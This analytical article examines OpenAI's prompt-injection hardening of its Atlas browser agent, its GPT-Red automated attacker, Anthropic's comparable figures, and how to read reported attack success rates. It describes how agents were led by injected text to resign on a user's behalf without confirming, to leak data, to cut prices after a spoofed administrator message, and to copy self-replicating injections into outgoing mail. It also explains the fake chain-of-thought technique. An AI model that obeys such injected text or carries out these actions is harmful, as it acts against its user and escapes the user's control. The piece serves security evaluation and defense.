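OpenAI told users that agents "are designed to ask for your confirmation" before actions such as sending an email, but the agent in the demonstration sent the resignation letter.

The published steps do not include such a prompt. Zenity Labs' *Hardening OpenAI's Atlas*, a commentary by a security vendor, presents the demonstration in five captioned steps, and the resignation comes directly after the malicious instructions. The final caption describes agent mode detecting an injection attempt after the security update.

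One likely explanation is that the confirmation depends on the model. In the July system card, OpenAI wrote that it had trained ChatGPT agent to ask before finalising such actions. If Atlas worked the same way, asking was a learned behaviour, and injected text could prevent it by misleading the model into treating the letter as already approved. Separate software that blocked the Send button until the user clicked would not depend on the model's judgement.

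OpenAI may instead have run the demonstration with confirmations switched off, perhaps because a simulated user cannot answer them, or with automatic approval. The images may also omit a step in which the user approved the letter without reading it properly. OpenAI describes the agent as following the email and resigning "on behalf of the user", which suggests that the agent did not ask but does not rule out the other explanations.

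OpenAI's earlier figures on confirmations do not settle whether the agent in the demonstration asked before acting. On a set of 607 tasks, Operator asked for confirmation 92% of the times it should have, and its o3 version 94%. ChatGPT agent scored 91%, which OpenAI considered an underestimate, and 99.9% on sending high-stakes communications, a category that should include a resignation letter. OpenAI presented these as tests of protection against the agent's own mistakes, and did not report how often the agent still asked when hostile text was steering it. If the agent in the demonstration skipped the prompt, the 99.9% figure is a poor guide to users' safety during an attack.

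Zenity Labs also found in its tests that Atlas sometimes asked permission before opening a link in a message and sometimes did not, depending on the request and what had happened earlier in the task. Zenity gave no counts, and as a security vendor it has an interest in finding such faults, but the behaviour is consistent with the model judging when to ask. Zenity suggested that an attacker could influence the confirmation question so that the user approves something harmless while the agent does something else, and promised to demonstrate this later.

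Watch Mode might also have helped. OpenAI had counted a logged-in email account among the sensitive settings that triggered it in ChatGPT agent. OpenAI did not mention Watch Mode when describing the demonstration, so it is unclear whether the imagined user was watching and failed to intervene.

The updated agent caught the attack, but the update combined a retrained model with stronger safeguards around it, and either could have caught the email. If a monitor had learned to recognise that message, the model itself might have been no better at spotting attacks than before.

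### A question OpenAI declined to answer

According to Tech Digest, an OpenAI spokesperson declined to say whether the new defenses had measurably reduced successful injections. The spokesperson said the company had worked with third parties on security since before Atlas launched. Tech Digest did not report who asked the question or its exact wording, which affects what the refusal means.

OpenAI may not have known the answer if the question was about attacks on real users, because its monitors may have missed some successful injections. If the question was about laboratory tests, OpenAI very probably had an answer and chose not to give it. The improvement may have been small, or large only against the attacker that the agent had trained on, or OpenAI may simply have had a policy of not giving such figures to reporters. The refusal is therefore poor evidence that the update failed, but it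 does suggest that OpenAI had not left the figures out by oversight, since someone had asked for them.

### What Anthropic published the month before

Anthropic makes the Claude models and Claude for Chrome, a browser extension that clicks and types for the user much as Atlas did. In November 2025, it published attack success rates for four of its models in *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use*. Its attacker tried and combined techniques already known to work, making 100 attempts in each test environment.

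Against Claude Opus 4.5 on its own, 8.0% of attacks succeeded. The safeguards from the extension's original launch reduced this only to 7.6%, and improved safeguards reduced it to 1.4%. The three other models had rates of 12.0% to 13.8% on their own and 1.9% to 2.4% with the improved safeguards. Anthropic reported these as per-attempt rates, with sample sizes of about 2,200 to 3,200 attempts for each combination of model and safeguards.

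These figures show where the improvement came from. Moving from Sonnet 4.5 to Opus 4.5 cut the rate for the model alone from 13.8% to 8.0%, and the new safeguards then cut it much further. The original safeguards had barely worked against this attacker, and the product was already in use. The Atlas update also combined a new model with stronger safeguards, but nobody outside OpenAI can separate their effects.

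Anthropic's disclosure also had gaps. The company ran the tests itself and didn't report false alarms, the effect on ordinary tasks, or the attack success rate in each environment. If 1.4% of 2,200 attempts succeeded, the roughly 31 successes could have been spread over 22 environments or concentrated in one. An attacker limited to known techniques is also a weaker test than one trained to find new ones, which OpenAI said it had built.

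Another test of the same model gave much higher attack success rates. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that the security firm Gray Swan found a single strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time against Opus 4.5, rising to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with 100. One model can therefore have a published rate of 1.4% or 63%, depending on the attacks, the safeguards and the counting method. If OpenAI had published a percentage in December, it would also have needed to describe the test.

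Anthropic continued to publish such results in 2026, when *Claude in Chrome is generally available* reported that no attack in the company's original test succeeded against its three newest models, even without some of the safeguards.

### How far secrecy explains the gaps

OpenAI did not say in December why it left out the figures. In its July system card, it said it had omitted attack details and changes to its defences "to avoid providing a roadmap for future attackers".

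The risk of misuse is a good reason to withhold attack texts, since anyone who reads a working injection can paste it into an email within minutes. The text might still work on another company's agent even after OpenAI has protected Atlas against it. The same reason applies to reasoning traces, because outside attackers could learn from the trace of a failed attack what made the agent suspicious.

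The case for withholding details is weaker for the training method. Knowing the reward or the computing budget would help somebody build a similar attacker, but they would also need a capable model, a great deal of computing power and, ideally, the defender's traces. Seven months later, OpenAI published an algorithm and many experimental results for GPT-Red, so it evidently came to think that much of this information was safe to release.

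The security argument for withholding aggregate rates is very weak. If OpenAI had written that the share of successful attacks fell from, say, 30% to 5%, outsiders would have learned that the agent still made mistakes, which OpenAI had already said, and roughly how many attempts an attack might take, which they could estimate by subscribing and trying. Rates for each type of attack are somewhat more useful to an attacker because they indicate the weakest point, but OpenAI had published those in July 2025, including the 67% score for resisting attempts to fetch and leak data. It published rates again the following summer, when it added injection results to the GPT-5.6 system card, as TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reported.

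OpenAI may have had a better reason to hesitate over publishing an attack success rate. The quickest way to produce one would have been to test the agent against OpenAI's own attacker, but the agent had just trained on that attacker's attacks, so a low rate would have overstated how well the update worked. Testing on held-out attacks would have avoided this problem but taken longer.

Publishing attack success rates also attracts criticism. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that new mitigations had cut the success rate of attacks on its extension's autonomous mode from 23.6% to 11.2%. Willison (2025) called 11.2% "still a catastrophic failure rate". He has also argued that 99% is a failing grade in application security, because a determined attacker will find the remaining gap. By that standard, almost any honest figure would have looked bad, and a company that publishes none avoids the criticism.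 This may help explain why OpenAI gave no figure, but that reason is unrelated to protecting users.

OpenAI could have allowed an independent check without revealing its attacks. Under a confidentiality agreement, an outside group could have run its own attacks against the old and new checkpoints and published only the success rates. Several cybersecurity organisations had already red-teamed ChatGPT agent before its release. It is unclear from the spokesperson's remark about third parties whether any of them had tested the December update.

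### OpenAI's own caveats

OpenAI wrote that prompt injection, like scams and social engineering on the web, was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". It acknowledged that agent mode "expands the security threat surface" and that deterministic security guarantees were hard to provide, meaning it could not promise the agent would always resist an attack. It expected attackers to adapt and the work to continue for years.

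The post's caveats did not cover OpenAI's own evidence. OpenAI did not warn that attacks in a simulator might behave differently in the live product, or that the agent might have learned to resist only attacks similar to those in its training. It had been more careful in its Operator system card, where it noted that its outside red-teamers had to avoid causing real harm, so their findings might not capture the worst real-world risks.

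The Decoder objected to OpenAI's comparison of prompt injection with scams. It argued that scams exploit human weaknesses such as inattention and trust, whereas prompt injection exploits a technical flaw that OpenAI is responsible for fixing. In its view, the comparison shifts responsibility to users or makes it seem acceptable for agents to fall for tricks because people do. The criticism is fair about responsibility, since users cannot retrain the model. But OpenAI was also predicting that attackers would keep finding new tricks, and that prediction does not depend on whether the weakness is human or technical.

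Anthropic's later results challenge the prediction. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported that no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, and contrasted this with OpenAI's statement. That is impressive, but even if the scenarios were a random sample of everything attackers might try, the result would be consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 2.3% at the 95% confidence level. Anthropic chose a fixed set of scenarios, so the uncertainty about new attacks is larger.

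OpenAI also repeated its advice to give the agent specific instructions instead of broad ones, and cautioned that this makes attacks harder but does not eliminate the risk. In its demonstration, the agent resigned on the user's behalf even though the user had given it a specific task, writing an out-of-office reply.

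## OpenAI's later experiments on trained attackers

On July 28, 2026, seven months after the Atlas post, OpenAI published *GPT-Red*, a paper by Eric Wallace and seventeen colleagues about its newer and larger attacker. The paper gives the training algorithm, compares several design choices and reports how often the attacker succeeded. It is better evidence than anything in the December post because it describes how OpenAI set up each test. However, OpenAI ran all the tests itself, mostly on its own models, and used a different attacker from the one it used on Atlas.

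### How firmly GPT-Red is tied to the Atlas attacker

OpenAI trained both attackers with reinforcement learning to write prompt injections, and both test drafts on the target before choosing one. The timing is also consistent with a link between them, since OpenAI ended its December post by promising to share more on this work soon. Xiangyu Qi, one of the paper's authors, appears to have worked on both projects, although the December post credits only OpenAI. Another author, Kai Xiao, co-wrote the 2024 paper on the earlier method.

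Neither the paper nor OpenAI's July post names the Atlas attacker as a precursor. The paper mentions the Atlas agent once, as an example of an agent that works from screenshots, and cites the Atlas launch announcement but not the December post.

OpenAI also gave two different starting points for its use of precursors. According to the *GPT-Red* post, it had used them in training every production model since GPT-5.3, but according to the paper, it began with GPT-5.2. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025, the same month as the Atlas update. If the paper is right, OpenAI was training its main models against such attackers at about the time it was hardening Atlas, rather than starting afterwards, as the post implies.

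The Atlas attacker was most likely an early relative of GPT-Red, perhaps a direct ancestor. The GPT-Red results are therefore good evidence of what this kind of method can do, but they don't measure the attacker OpenAI used on Atlas.

### What the attacker could change and see

Under the threat model, which specifies what an attacker can do and know, GPT-Red could alter one tool response in the defender's run or a small number of unprivileged files. A tool response is whatever a piece of software returns to the agent, such as a search result or the body of an email. If the defender was searching the web, GPT-Red could replace a single result. If the defender was making slides, GPT-Red could add or edit a few inessential files, such as downloaded market reports. It could not change files that the agent is supposed to obey, such as one containing a user's standing instructions for a coding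 agent.

These limits matter because an attacker trained only to succeed will break them if it can. For example, it might rewrite the search tool's output format, which no outsider could do by editing a web page. The defender would learn nothing useful from such an attack. The researchers therefore fixed the position of the attack in advance and sometimes restricted its length or format. Ordinary programs and language-model judges rejected attacks that broke these rules. The researchers considered the checks highly effective, but based this on qualitative inspection and gave no error rate.

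GPT-Red typically received the user's latest message and the original text it would alter. It could also query the defender a limited number of times. After a query, it sometimes received the full record of the defender's run, and often the token log-likelihoods, which reflect the probability the defender assigned to each token.

Those probabilities reveal progress that a pass or fail result would hide. If one draft gives the defender a one-in-10,000 chance of running a harmful command and the next raises it to one in 100, both will almost always fail, but the second is a hundred times more likely to work. An attacker given the probabilities can therefore keep the better draft.

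The threat model tightly limits what the attacker can change but assumes it knows a lot, including the user's request. Someone who plants text in a banner advertisement does not know what the next visitor will ask an agent to do. This can matter, since the 2025 email attack on ChatGPT that OpenAI described in March worked half the time with one particular user request. An attack that GPT-Red had fitted to a known request might work less often when the request is unknown.

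In December, OpenAI stressed that its attacker had an advantage over outsiders because it could see the agent's private reasoning. In July, it described GPT-Red's access as "black-box", meaning that the attacker sends inputs and sees results without looking inside the model. The two descriptions differ partly in emphasis, because a full record of the defender's run would normally include its reasoning. But GPT-Red received that record only some of the time, so it also had to learn to attack with less information.

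| | Automated attacker (December 2025) | GPT-Red (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Target | The browser agent in Atlas | Many models, in browsing, email, coding, screenshot and chat tasks |
| Starting model | Unnamed "frontier" models | GPT-5.5 |
| How it tested drafts | A simulator that ran the agent | A tool that ran the defender, and a terminal for writing files and code |
| Feedback on a draft | Full trace of reasoning and actions | Sometimes the full record, often token probabilities, and comments from judge models |
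| What it could alter | Not stated | One tool response or a few unprivileged files |
| Opponents in training | Not stated | Several defenders that trained at the same time |
| Computing power | "High-compute" | Roughly that of the reinforcement learning stage for a recent GPT-5 model |

OpenAI called GPT-Red the largest documented safety training run. It did not say how much computing power the run used, and other companies may have done larger runs without publishing them.

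### The self-play algorithm

The researchers started both sides from models that were already good at reasoning, then repeated seven steps:

1. Choose a training environment, which consists of a conversation, a set of files and one defender model.
2. Choose a place for the attack, usually a tool response, and a goal for the attacker, such as deleting a directory or sending a secret key to an outside address. Give the attacker the information the threat model allows.
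3. Let the attacker draft, test its drafts on the defender and submit a final attack. Discard the test runs.
4. Check that the final attack obeys the rules. If it doesn't, the reward is 0.
5. Insert the attack at the chosen place and let the defender carry on from there.
6. Calculate the rewards, checking whether the attack achieved its goal and whether the defender finished the user's task.
7. Use reinforcement learning to update the attacker and the defender.

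Because the researchers discard the test runs, GPT-Red's reward depends on a new run of the defender. Language models' outputs vary between runs, so a draft attack that worked in testing may fail in the scored run. An attack that works half the time gets half as much reward on average as one that always works, which pushes the attacker towards reliable attacks.

In one published transcript, the defender had to follow a fixed rule for classifying messages, and the attacker wrote a script that tried five versions of an attack five times each. Four versions worked every time and the fifth worked once, and the attacker submitted one of the four. Writing code also let it run many more tests than it could have run one by one, since each would have used up part of the limited amount of text the model can hold at once.

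The two rewards in step 6 are usually not direct opposites. If the defender ignores the attack but fails to finish the user's task, neither side earns a full reward, so the attacker gains nothing by merely confusing the defender. In the simpler direct-injection tasks, which test only whether the defender kept a rule, one side's success is often the other's failure.

OpenAI converted tasks it already used to train its models' abilities into environments where GPT-Red could practise attacks, so new tasks for the models also became new tasks for the attacker. It mixed ordinary training tasks into GPT-Red's training to keep it honest and good at coding and following instructions. Without these qualities, the attacker would be harder for OpenAI's staff to direct.

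The paper is a little unclear about which models GPT-Red trained against. The algorithm trains the defenders alongside the attacker, but the description of the final run refers to a set of past models up to GPT-5.5. OpenAI may have used those models as starting points for the defenders, or kept some of them fixed.

### Testing the parts of the design

The researchers tested several parts of the method separately, mostly using direct injection. These tests require fewer resources than tests on full agents, and a program can often check the results.

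Even an attacker without red-team training does better when it can see the results of its earlier attempts, as the comparison of sequential with independent queries (known as best-of-N) showed. The researchers also gave GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 the same tool for querying the defender in scenarios from a public contest. GPT-Red broke more of the scenarios with the same number of queries and tended to use the tool more. Training therefore adds to the benefit that an ordinary model gets from the tool.

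In another experiment, the researchers tested whether the attacker needs to keep learning. They trained a smaller GPT-5 model as a defender against each of three attackers: a fixed model with a prompt, the same kind of fixed model with the query tool, and an attacker that trained through self-play. The defender that faced the self-play attacker improved fastest and ended up the most resistant on held-out tests of direct injection. A learning attacker keeps finding new weaknesses, so the defender can continue to improve after it has learned to resist everything a fixed attacker writes.

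However, the held-out tests were somewhat biased toward self-play. OpenAI built most of its direct-injection benchmarks from attacks written by its own automated attackers, some of which had been trained in much the same way. The result would be more convincing if the tests had relied mainly on attacks written by people.

During self-play, the attacker's success rate against a given defender rose, dipped when the defender learned to resist its current strategy, and recovered when the attacker found another. Simple attacks appeared early and more elaborate ones later. OpenAI hoped for this pattern, but it could also arise if the two models kept adapting without getting any better. For example, the attacker might switch to a second trick, the defender might forget how to resist the first, and the attacker might then go back to it.

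To check whether the attacker was going in circles, the researchers tested saved versions of it against saved versions of the defender from different points in training. Later attackers were almost always better than earlier ones at breaking every version of the defender. An attacker going in circles would have lost some of its ability against early defenders, so this is good evidence of real progress, at least on the direct-injection task they used. The researchers also said that training the attacker alone had made it narrow and repetitive, but they did not publish those results.

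When the attacker trained with a single defender in early runs, it also often settled on a narrow class of attacks. The researchers found that training with a group of defenders, particularly ones resistant to different attacks, encouraged the attacker to look for each model's particular weakness. In one demonstration, they trained an early version of GPT-Red against nine fixed models, then tried the attacks it had found for each model on the other eight. Many attacks still worked, but some did not, which suggests that the attacker had learned to fit its attacks to its opponent. The demonstration is weaker evidence that a group of defenders leads to more varied attacks, because the researchers did not publish a matching measurement for the single-defender runs.

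In December, OpenAI had one product to protect, Atlas. If it trained the attacker against the Atlas agent alone, the later experiments suggest that the attacker probably found a narrower range of attacks than it could have. OpenAI would then have retrained the agent on that narrower range.

### The attacks it found

Early in training, GPT-Red's attacks were crude commands to ignore previous instructions, but later ones were much more convincing. The best known is the "fake chain-of-thought" attack, in which the injected text imitates the defender's reasoning, and the defender then treats the attacker's conclusions as ones it has already reached. In The Next Web's *OpenAI built an AI super-hacker to break its own models*, OpenAI researcher Chris Choquette-Choo compared it to telling someone that 1+1=3 and that they have already verified it. According to OpenAI's July post, an early version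 of GPT-Red discovered these attacks, which succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1.

OpenAI called the attack novel, though according to a footnote in the paper, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell found it independently at about the same time. Access to reasoning traces would make it easier to imitate a model's way of thinking, but since other researchers had the same idea, OpenAI's privileged access probably gave it a head start at most.

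The other published attacks on agents also depend on false authority. Their text was disguised as a system notice, a missing step in a software check, or an instruction for filling in a template. The goals included stealing company data and login credentials, diverting a payment and installing malicious software. The researchers described these examples as randomly chosen, so they are more informative than a single demonstration like the resignation letter.

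They are also short, and most required the defender to take only one or two harmful actions, such as uploading a folder or adding a sentence to its answer. Neither of the July publications reports success rates by attack length, so OpenAI's December claim about workflows of tens or hundreds of steps still lacks published support.

Some of the direct-injection "successes" were not really security failures. One type of attack exploits ambiguous rules. For example, if a rule forbids certain symbols, the attacker can ask for a reply in a different writing system, which the automatic grader marks as a violation. Another type requests such an elaborate data structure that the defender makes a formatting mistake. The researchers acknowledged that their attackers commonly exploited ambiguous rules, a mild version of the grader-fooling that Beutel and colleagues had warned about in 2024.

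### The contest scenarios

OpenAI's most widely quoted figure comes from a rerun of a public contest described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026). The scenarios and goals differed from those in GPT-Red's training. OpenAI replaced the human contestants' attacks with new ones written by GPT-Red and used GPT-5.1 as the defender. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for the human red-teamers.

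Part of the gap between 84% and 13% comes from being able to practise on the target, and the rest comes from training. The paper also includes results for GPT-5.5, which had no special training as an attacker. When GPT-5.5 wrote a single attack without access to the defender, it did about as well as the people. When it could test its attacks on the defender first, it did much better. GPT-Red, which also had this access, did better still.

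If each draft has a 13% chance of success in any scenario, an attacker that can test 13 independent drafts will find at least one that works in about 84% of scenarios (1 − 0.87¹³). This is a rough calculation. Real scenarios vary in difficulty, and in some no draft will work, so an untrained attacker would need more than 13 attempts to reach 84%. Still, the effect of repeated testing makes the gap between 13% and 84% less surprising.

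OpenAI didn't say in either July publication how many attempts the human contestants made at each scenario, how long they spent or how much computing GPT-Red's attacks used. These details would affect the comparison, because writing a few attacks by hand in an evening is a rather different task from having a model run hundreds of tests, even if the latter is exactly what OpenAI wants from automation.

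The contest format also suited GPT-Red. Each scenario gave the attacker a fixed goal and a fixed place for its text, as GPT-Red's training had. Outside the contest, a human attacker can look for a different goal, a different way in or a weakness that no scenario covers. The researchers wrote in a footnote that the result does not mean GPT-Red is universally better than human red-teamers, because people may find new scenarios or classes of attack that it would not consider. Dylan Hunn, one of the paper's lead authors, praised a more specific skill. He said the model is "very, very good at finding exactly what will work", according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details GPT-Red, an AI that attacks its own models* (2026).

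The result shows that GPT-Red's skill carried over to unfamiliar scenarios, which addresses one worry about trained attackers, that they might do well only on the tasks they practised. It is less clear how far the skill carries over to unfamiliar defenders. In another test, the researchers collected attacks from GPT-Red's training and replayed them against GPT models it had not trained against, up to GPT-5.2. The attacks worked up to nearly twice as often on the earlier GPT-5 models. They transferred, but the researchers did not report how often they succeeded.

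### Ten data thefts from a coding agent

OpenAI also tested GPT-Red on Codex CLI, its command-line coding agent, running on GPT-5.4 mini. GPT-Red had to make the agent leak private data in each of ten tasks that were not in its training. It could move freely between the tasks and apply what it learned from one to the next. OpenAI compared GPT-Red with GPT-5.5 in the same set-up.

Both attackers did about equally well on the easier tasks. GPT-5.5 then stopped making progress, while GPT-Red went on to succeed at harder ones. According to the July post, GPT-Red also needed fewer tokens for its successes.

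This is the clearest evidence that the training itself helped. GPT-Red began as GPT-5.5, and both attackers had the same tools and tasks, so the main difference was the red-team training. The test was small, with ten tasks and three runs for each attacker, and the target was a small model. GPT-Red had also trained on attacking coding agents, though not on these tasks or this way of working, so the test was only partly new to it.

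### The office vending machine

The vending-machine test came closest to an attack on a real system. Andon Labs, which tests AI agents by letting them run businesses, had installed a vending machine in OpenAI's office. An agent called Vendy managed it, talking to customers on Slack, tracking stock, setting prices and placing orders. OpenAI asked GPT-Red to cut the price of an expensive item to the minimum of $0.50, order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order.

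GPT-Red had a description of the system and a close simulation of it, where it could send messages and see which tools the agent used in response. After trying many messages there, it attacked the real agent and achieved all three goals, using false information that made its message appear to come from a trusted administrator. OpenAI disclosed the weaknesses, and in July it reported that new safeguards were being tested.

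This result partly fills a gap in the December post, which did not report whether attacks that worked in OpenAI's simulator also worked in the live product. Attacks developed in a simulation transferred to a live system, even though GPT-Red had incomplete information about that system's underlying model and design. But the test covered only one system and three goals, and OpenAI did not say how many live attempts GPT-Red needed. Few outsiders would have such an accurate simulation to practise on, although an attacker who can set up their own copy of a widely sold agent might come close.

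The attack was also closer to direct injection than to indirect injection. GPT-Red wrote to the agent as a customer would, and the victims were the machine's operator and the other customers. In the Atlas demonstration, the victim was the agent's user, who had never seen the hostile text.

### Injections that copy themselves

On September 25, 2026, OpenAI published "Self-replicating prompt injections exist", a post about a GPT-Red-style attacker it had trained with an additional goal. The injection had to make the defender both carry out a harmful task and repeat the injection somewhere others might read it, such as in an outgoing email. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) dates the finding to June 27 and reports that OpenAI saw no effects outside simulated tools.

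In the simplest case, a user asked an agent to answer an email, and hidden text in the email told the agent to include the whole message in its reply. The reply carried the injection to its recipient, whose own agent might do the same. In another case, a false system warning led an agent to delete a folder of reports and copy the attack into a file. In these examples, single agents reproduced an injection, but OpenAI did not demonstrate one spreading through a chain of agents.

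The attackers in these cases were less specialised than the headlines suggested. CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026) reported that a GPT-Red-style model based on GPT-5.4-mini found the email and file attacks, against a defender also based on GPT-5.4-mini. GPT-5.5 running in Codex found the most complicated attack, which led an agent through several Slack messages and then got it to repost the injection. As far as the report indicates, GPT-5.5 had no special red-team training. A capable general model with good tools can therefore find some elaborate attacks without such training, which helps outsiders as well as OpenAI.

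The finding also shows that the choice of goals matters. When OpenAI gave the attacker a new objective, the attacker found a kind of attack that OpenAI considered new. GPT-Red can search very thoroughly for ways to achieve a goal, but researchers still decide which harms to look for. OpenAI has since added self-replication to the goals it uses in training.

### What bears on a browser agent like Atlas

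Several of GPT-Red's training environments resemble parts of the Atlas agent's work. In some, the attacker edited the text of one website, or the body of an email or calendar entry, before the defender read it. These defenders received the content as text through special software, whereas Atlas worked through the pages themselves.

The closest match is the environment that the researchers compared with Atlas, in which the defender sees screenshots of a computer and decides where to click. GPT-Red could change only a region of the page that the researchers had selected in advance, such as a banner advertisement or a block of user comments. It had to submit its attack as a picture, which it made with OpenAI's image generator and could revise first. The picture had to look natural enough that the attack was not obvious. In a related environment, GPT-Red produced a realistic coffee shop receipt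 with a hostile web address in the design.

However, the researchers wrote that GPT-Red had received less training on images than on text, and less on attacks that take several turns of conversation. SiliconANGLE called it weak in both areas and reported that human testers would keep covering them. The gap in images is serious for an agent that navigates by screenshots. Attacks over several turns probably mattered less to Atlas users, since a hostile web page usually doesn't involve a conversation with the agent, though an attacker could exchange a series of emails with it.

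OpenAI has shown that it can train a strong attacker against agents that work with text, but it has published no attack results for GPT-Red against an agent that browses by screenshot, as Atlas did. The contest scenarios used function calls, the Codex tests used typed commands, and Vendy used Slack. The threat model also limits the attacker to one tool response or a few files, while a real attacker could spread an attack over several web pages or messages, as the later Slack attack seems to have done.

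## OpenAI's later measurements of the retrained models

GPT-5.6, released in July 2026, was the first production model that OpenAI trained against the finished GPT-Red. OpenAI published its test results in the *GPT-Red* post and paper, and in system cards (the safety reports it issues with its models). In every comparison OpenAI published, GPT-5.6 resisted prompt injection at least as well as earlier models, and often far better. The size of the gain depends heavily on which attacks OpenAI used and how it counted them.

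### Weaker attacks for training, stronger ones for testing

For one held-out test, OpenAI ran a set of GPT-Red's attacks several times each against a defender model and measured how often each one worked. It then trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. This is harder than a random split because the test attacks had all worked more often than any of the training attacks.

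In each broad area, such as web search or function calling, OpenAI also kept one dataset, with its own tasks and scenarios, out of GPT-5.6's training. It kept out all agentic coding, in which the agent edits files and runs commands. According to the *GPT-Red* paper, the share of attacks that GPT-5.6 resisted rose above 50% across these held-out tests during training, and reached 89% at best.

These are the least flattering figures OpenAI published for GPT-5.6, and probably the most informative. At the lower end of the range, close to half the attacks may still have worked. But the model had become more resistant even with attacks and tasks it had never trained on, which suggests it had learned something general about untrusted text. In one published coding example, the output of a software check contained a false notice with instructions to download and run a script from an outside address.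 GPT-5.5 changed the project's settings to do so, while GPT-5.6 ran the checks directly and did not run the script.

The design has two weaknesses. OpenAI classed attacks as strong by how well they worked against one defender, but it found in its own experiments that attacks fitted to one model do not always work on another. Some of the "strong" attacks may therefore have posed little danger to GPT-5.6. GPT-Red also wrote both halves, so the split is weak evidence of how the model would handle an attacker that uses different methods.

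### The contest scenarios again

OpenAI ran two further tests based on the public contest that Dziemian and colleagues described. In one, it replayed the contestants' attacks against GPT-5.6. None worked, though the grader wrongly marked one as a success. However, the contestants had written those attacks in late 2025 against other models, and could not revise them in response to GPT-5.6's behavior. The result shows that GPT-5.6 resists a set of known attacks, which is a weak test for a model released more than six months later.

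In the other test, GPT-Red wrote new attacks for the contest scenarios against each model from GPT-5.3 onwards, testing its drafts on the model as it went. Its average success rate fell with each model and was below 4% for GPT-5.6. On August 3, OpenAI added a very similar test to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). TechRepublic reported success rates of 3.77% against Sol, the largest of the three GPT-5.6 models, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna, the cheapest. The rates may be slightly lower for the smaller models because they sometimes fail to carry out the attacker's task, or the differences may be noise.

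OpenAI ran the contest test without system-level safeguards, which inflates the rate, but its method of counting probably lowers it. OpenAI defined the rate as successful attacks divided by all queries to the defender. GPT-Red sends many drafts before it finds a good one, so the average appears to mix rough drafts with finished attacks. The attack GPT-Red chose would probably have succeeded more than 4% of the time.

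### Direct injection

OpenAI compared GPT-5.6 with GPT-5.1 on six collections of direct injections. OpenAI's automated attackers wrote five of them. Some of these attackers specialised in one technique, such as faking a system message or using odd formatting to exploit ambiguous rules, and one had trained against ten strong defenders. The sixth came from Tensor Trust, an online game in which players try to talk a model into granting access without the right password.

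GPT-5.6 did better on all six. The *GPT-Red* paper highlights the collection of fake chain-of-thought attacks, of which GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%.

The *GPT-Red* post reports a much lower failure rate on a different test, with GPT-5.6 Sol failing on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. It also reports one-sixth as many failures on OpenAI's hardest direct-injection benchmark as the company's best production model had four months earlier. The post doesn't give the underlying rates, so the drop could be from 60% to 10% or from 0.6% to 0.1%.

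In direct injection tests, GPT-5.6 failed on 4.1% of fake chain-of-thought attacks, about 80 times its 0.05% failure rate across everything GPT-Red tried. The fake chain-of-thought attacks came from an attacker that specialised in one strong technique. For the system card's version of the test, OpenAI had also improved the grading so that attackers could no longer win by exploiting ambiguous rules. This made the test fairer, but it also removed some easy successes that would have raised the failure rate in older tests.

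### Why the figures cannot be set side by side

| Test of GPT-5.6 | Type of injection | Author of the attacks | What OpenAI counted | Attacks that worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger attacks, withheld datasets and coding | Indirect | GPT-Red | Share of attacks | From 11% to under 50% |
| Contest attacks replayed | Indirect | People, in late 2025 | Share of attacks | None |
| Contest scenarios with new attacks | Indirect | GPT-Red, adapting | Share of attempts | Under 4% |
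| Fake chain-of-thought collection | Direct | A specialised OpenAI attacker | Share of attacks | 4.1% |
| GPT-Red's direct injections | Direct | GPT-Red, adapting | Share of attempts | 0.05% |

GPT-Red's published success rates against GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.6 are not directly comparable, although both come from the same contest scenarios. GPT-Red broke 84% of the scenarios against GPT-5.1, while under 4% of its attempts succeeded against GPT-5.6. If GPT-Red made 20 attempts at each scenario, a 4% success rate per attempt could mean that it broke anywhere from 4% to 80% of the scenarios, and 80% would hardly be an improvement on GPT-5.1. The actual share is very likely between these extremes, but OpenAI's two figures do not show where.

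For somebody who asks an agent to read their email, the closest figure is the 3.77% for indirect injection. That is about 75 times higher than the 0.05% figure, which is the most impressive but the least relevant to a browser agent because it concerns direct injection.

### What repeated attempts do to a small rate

If each try independently has a chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in n tries is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The table shows the result for three of OpenAI's rates, including one for GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model that followed GPT-5.6 in September 2026.

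| Chance per try | After 10 tries | After 100 tries | After 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% (roughly GPT-5.6, indirect) | 34% | 98% | Almost 100% |
| 0.21% (GPT-6 Astra, indirect) | 2% | 19% | 88% |
| 0.05% (GPT-5.6 Sol, direct) | 0.5% | 5% | 39% |

It is doubtful that the attempts are independent, so the table's figures could be too high or too low. An average success rate of 4% could mean that attacks work on one try in 25 in every scenario. It could also mean that they always work in 4% of scenarios and never in the rest, in which case repeated tries don't help and the 98% in the table falls to 4%. Sending the same text repeatedly also tends to produce the same response. But an adaptive attacker improves with each try. The figures also don't account for the possibility that, in a real product, the company might notice a hundred hostile emails and block the sender.

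An attacker who doesn't care who the victim is can expect 400 successes if 10,000 agents each read one hostile message and 4% of such messages work. At 0.21%, the expected number is 21. These figures don't require the attempts to be independent, but they assume that the message is as good as GPT-Red's average attempt and that no other safeguard stops it. The lower rate therefore protects most potential victims, but doesn't necessarily make a large campaign pointless.

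### Did the training cause the gains?

OpenAI trained both the defender and the attacker, built most of the tests and graded the results. Outsiders cannot check many of its choices, such as which attacks to keep and when to end a test, though this is no reason to think that it misreported anything.

The contest test also favoured the defender in that GPT-5.6 had trained on GPT-Red's attacks, while GPT-Red had never trained against GPT-5.6. GPT-Red could, however, test drafts on GPT-5.6 during the contest. A version of GPT-Red that had trained against GPT-5.6 would probably have succeeded more often. OpenAI expects something similar, since it plans to use each more robust model to train a stronger attacker.

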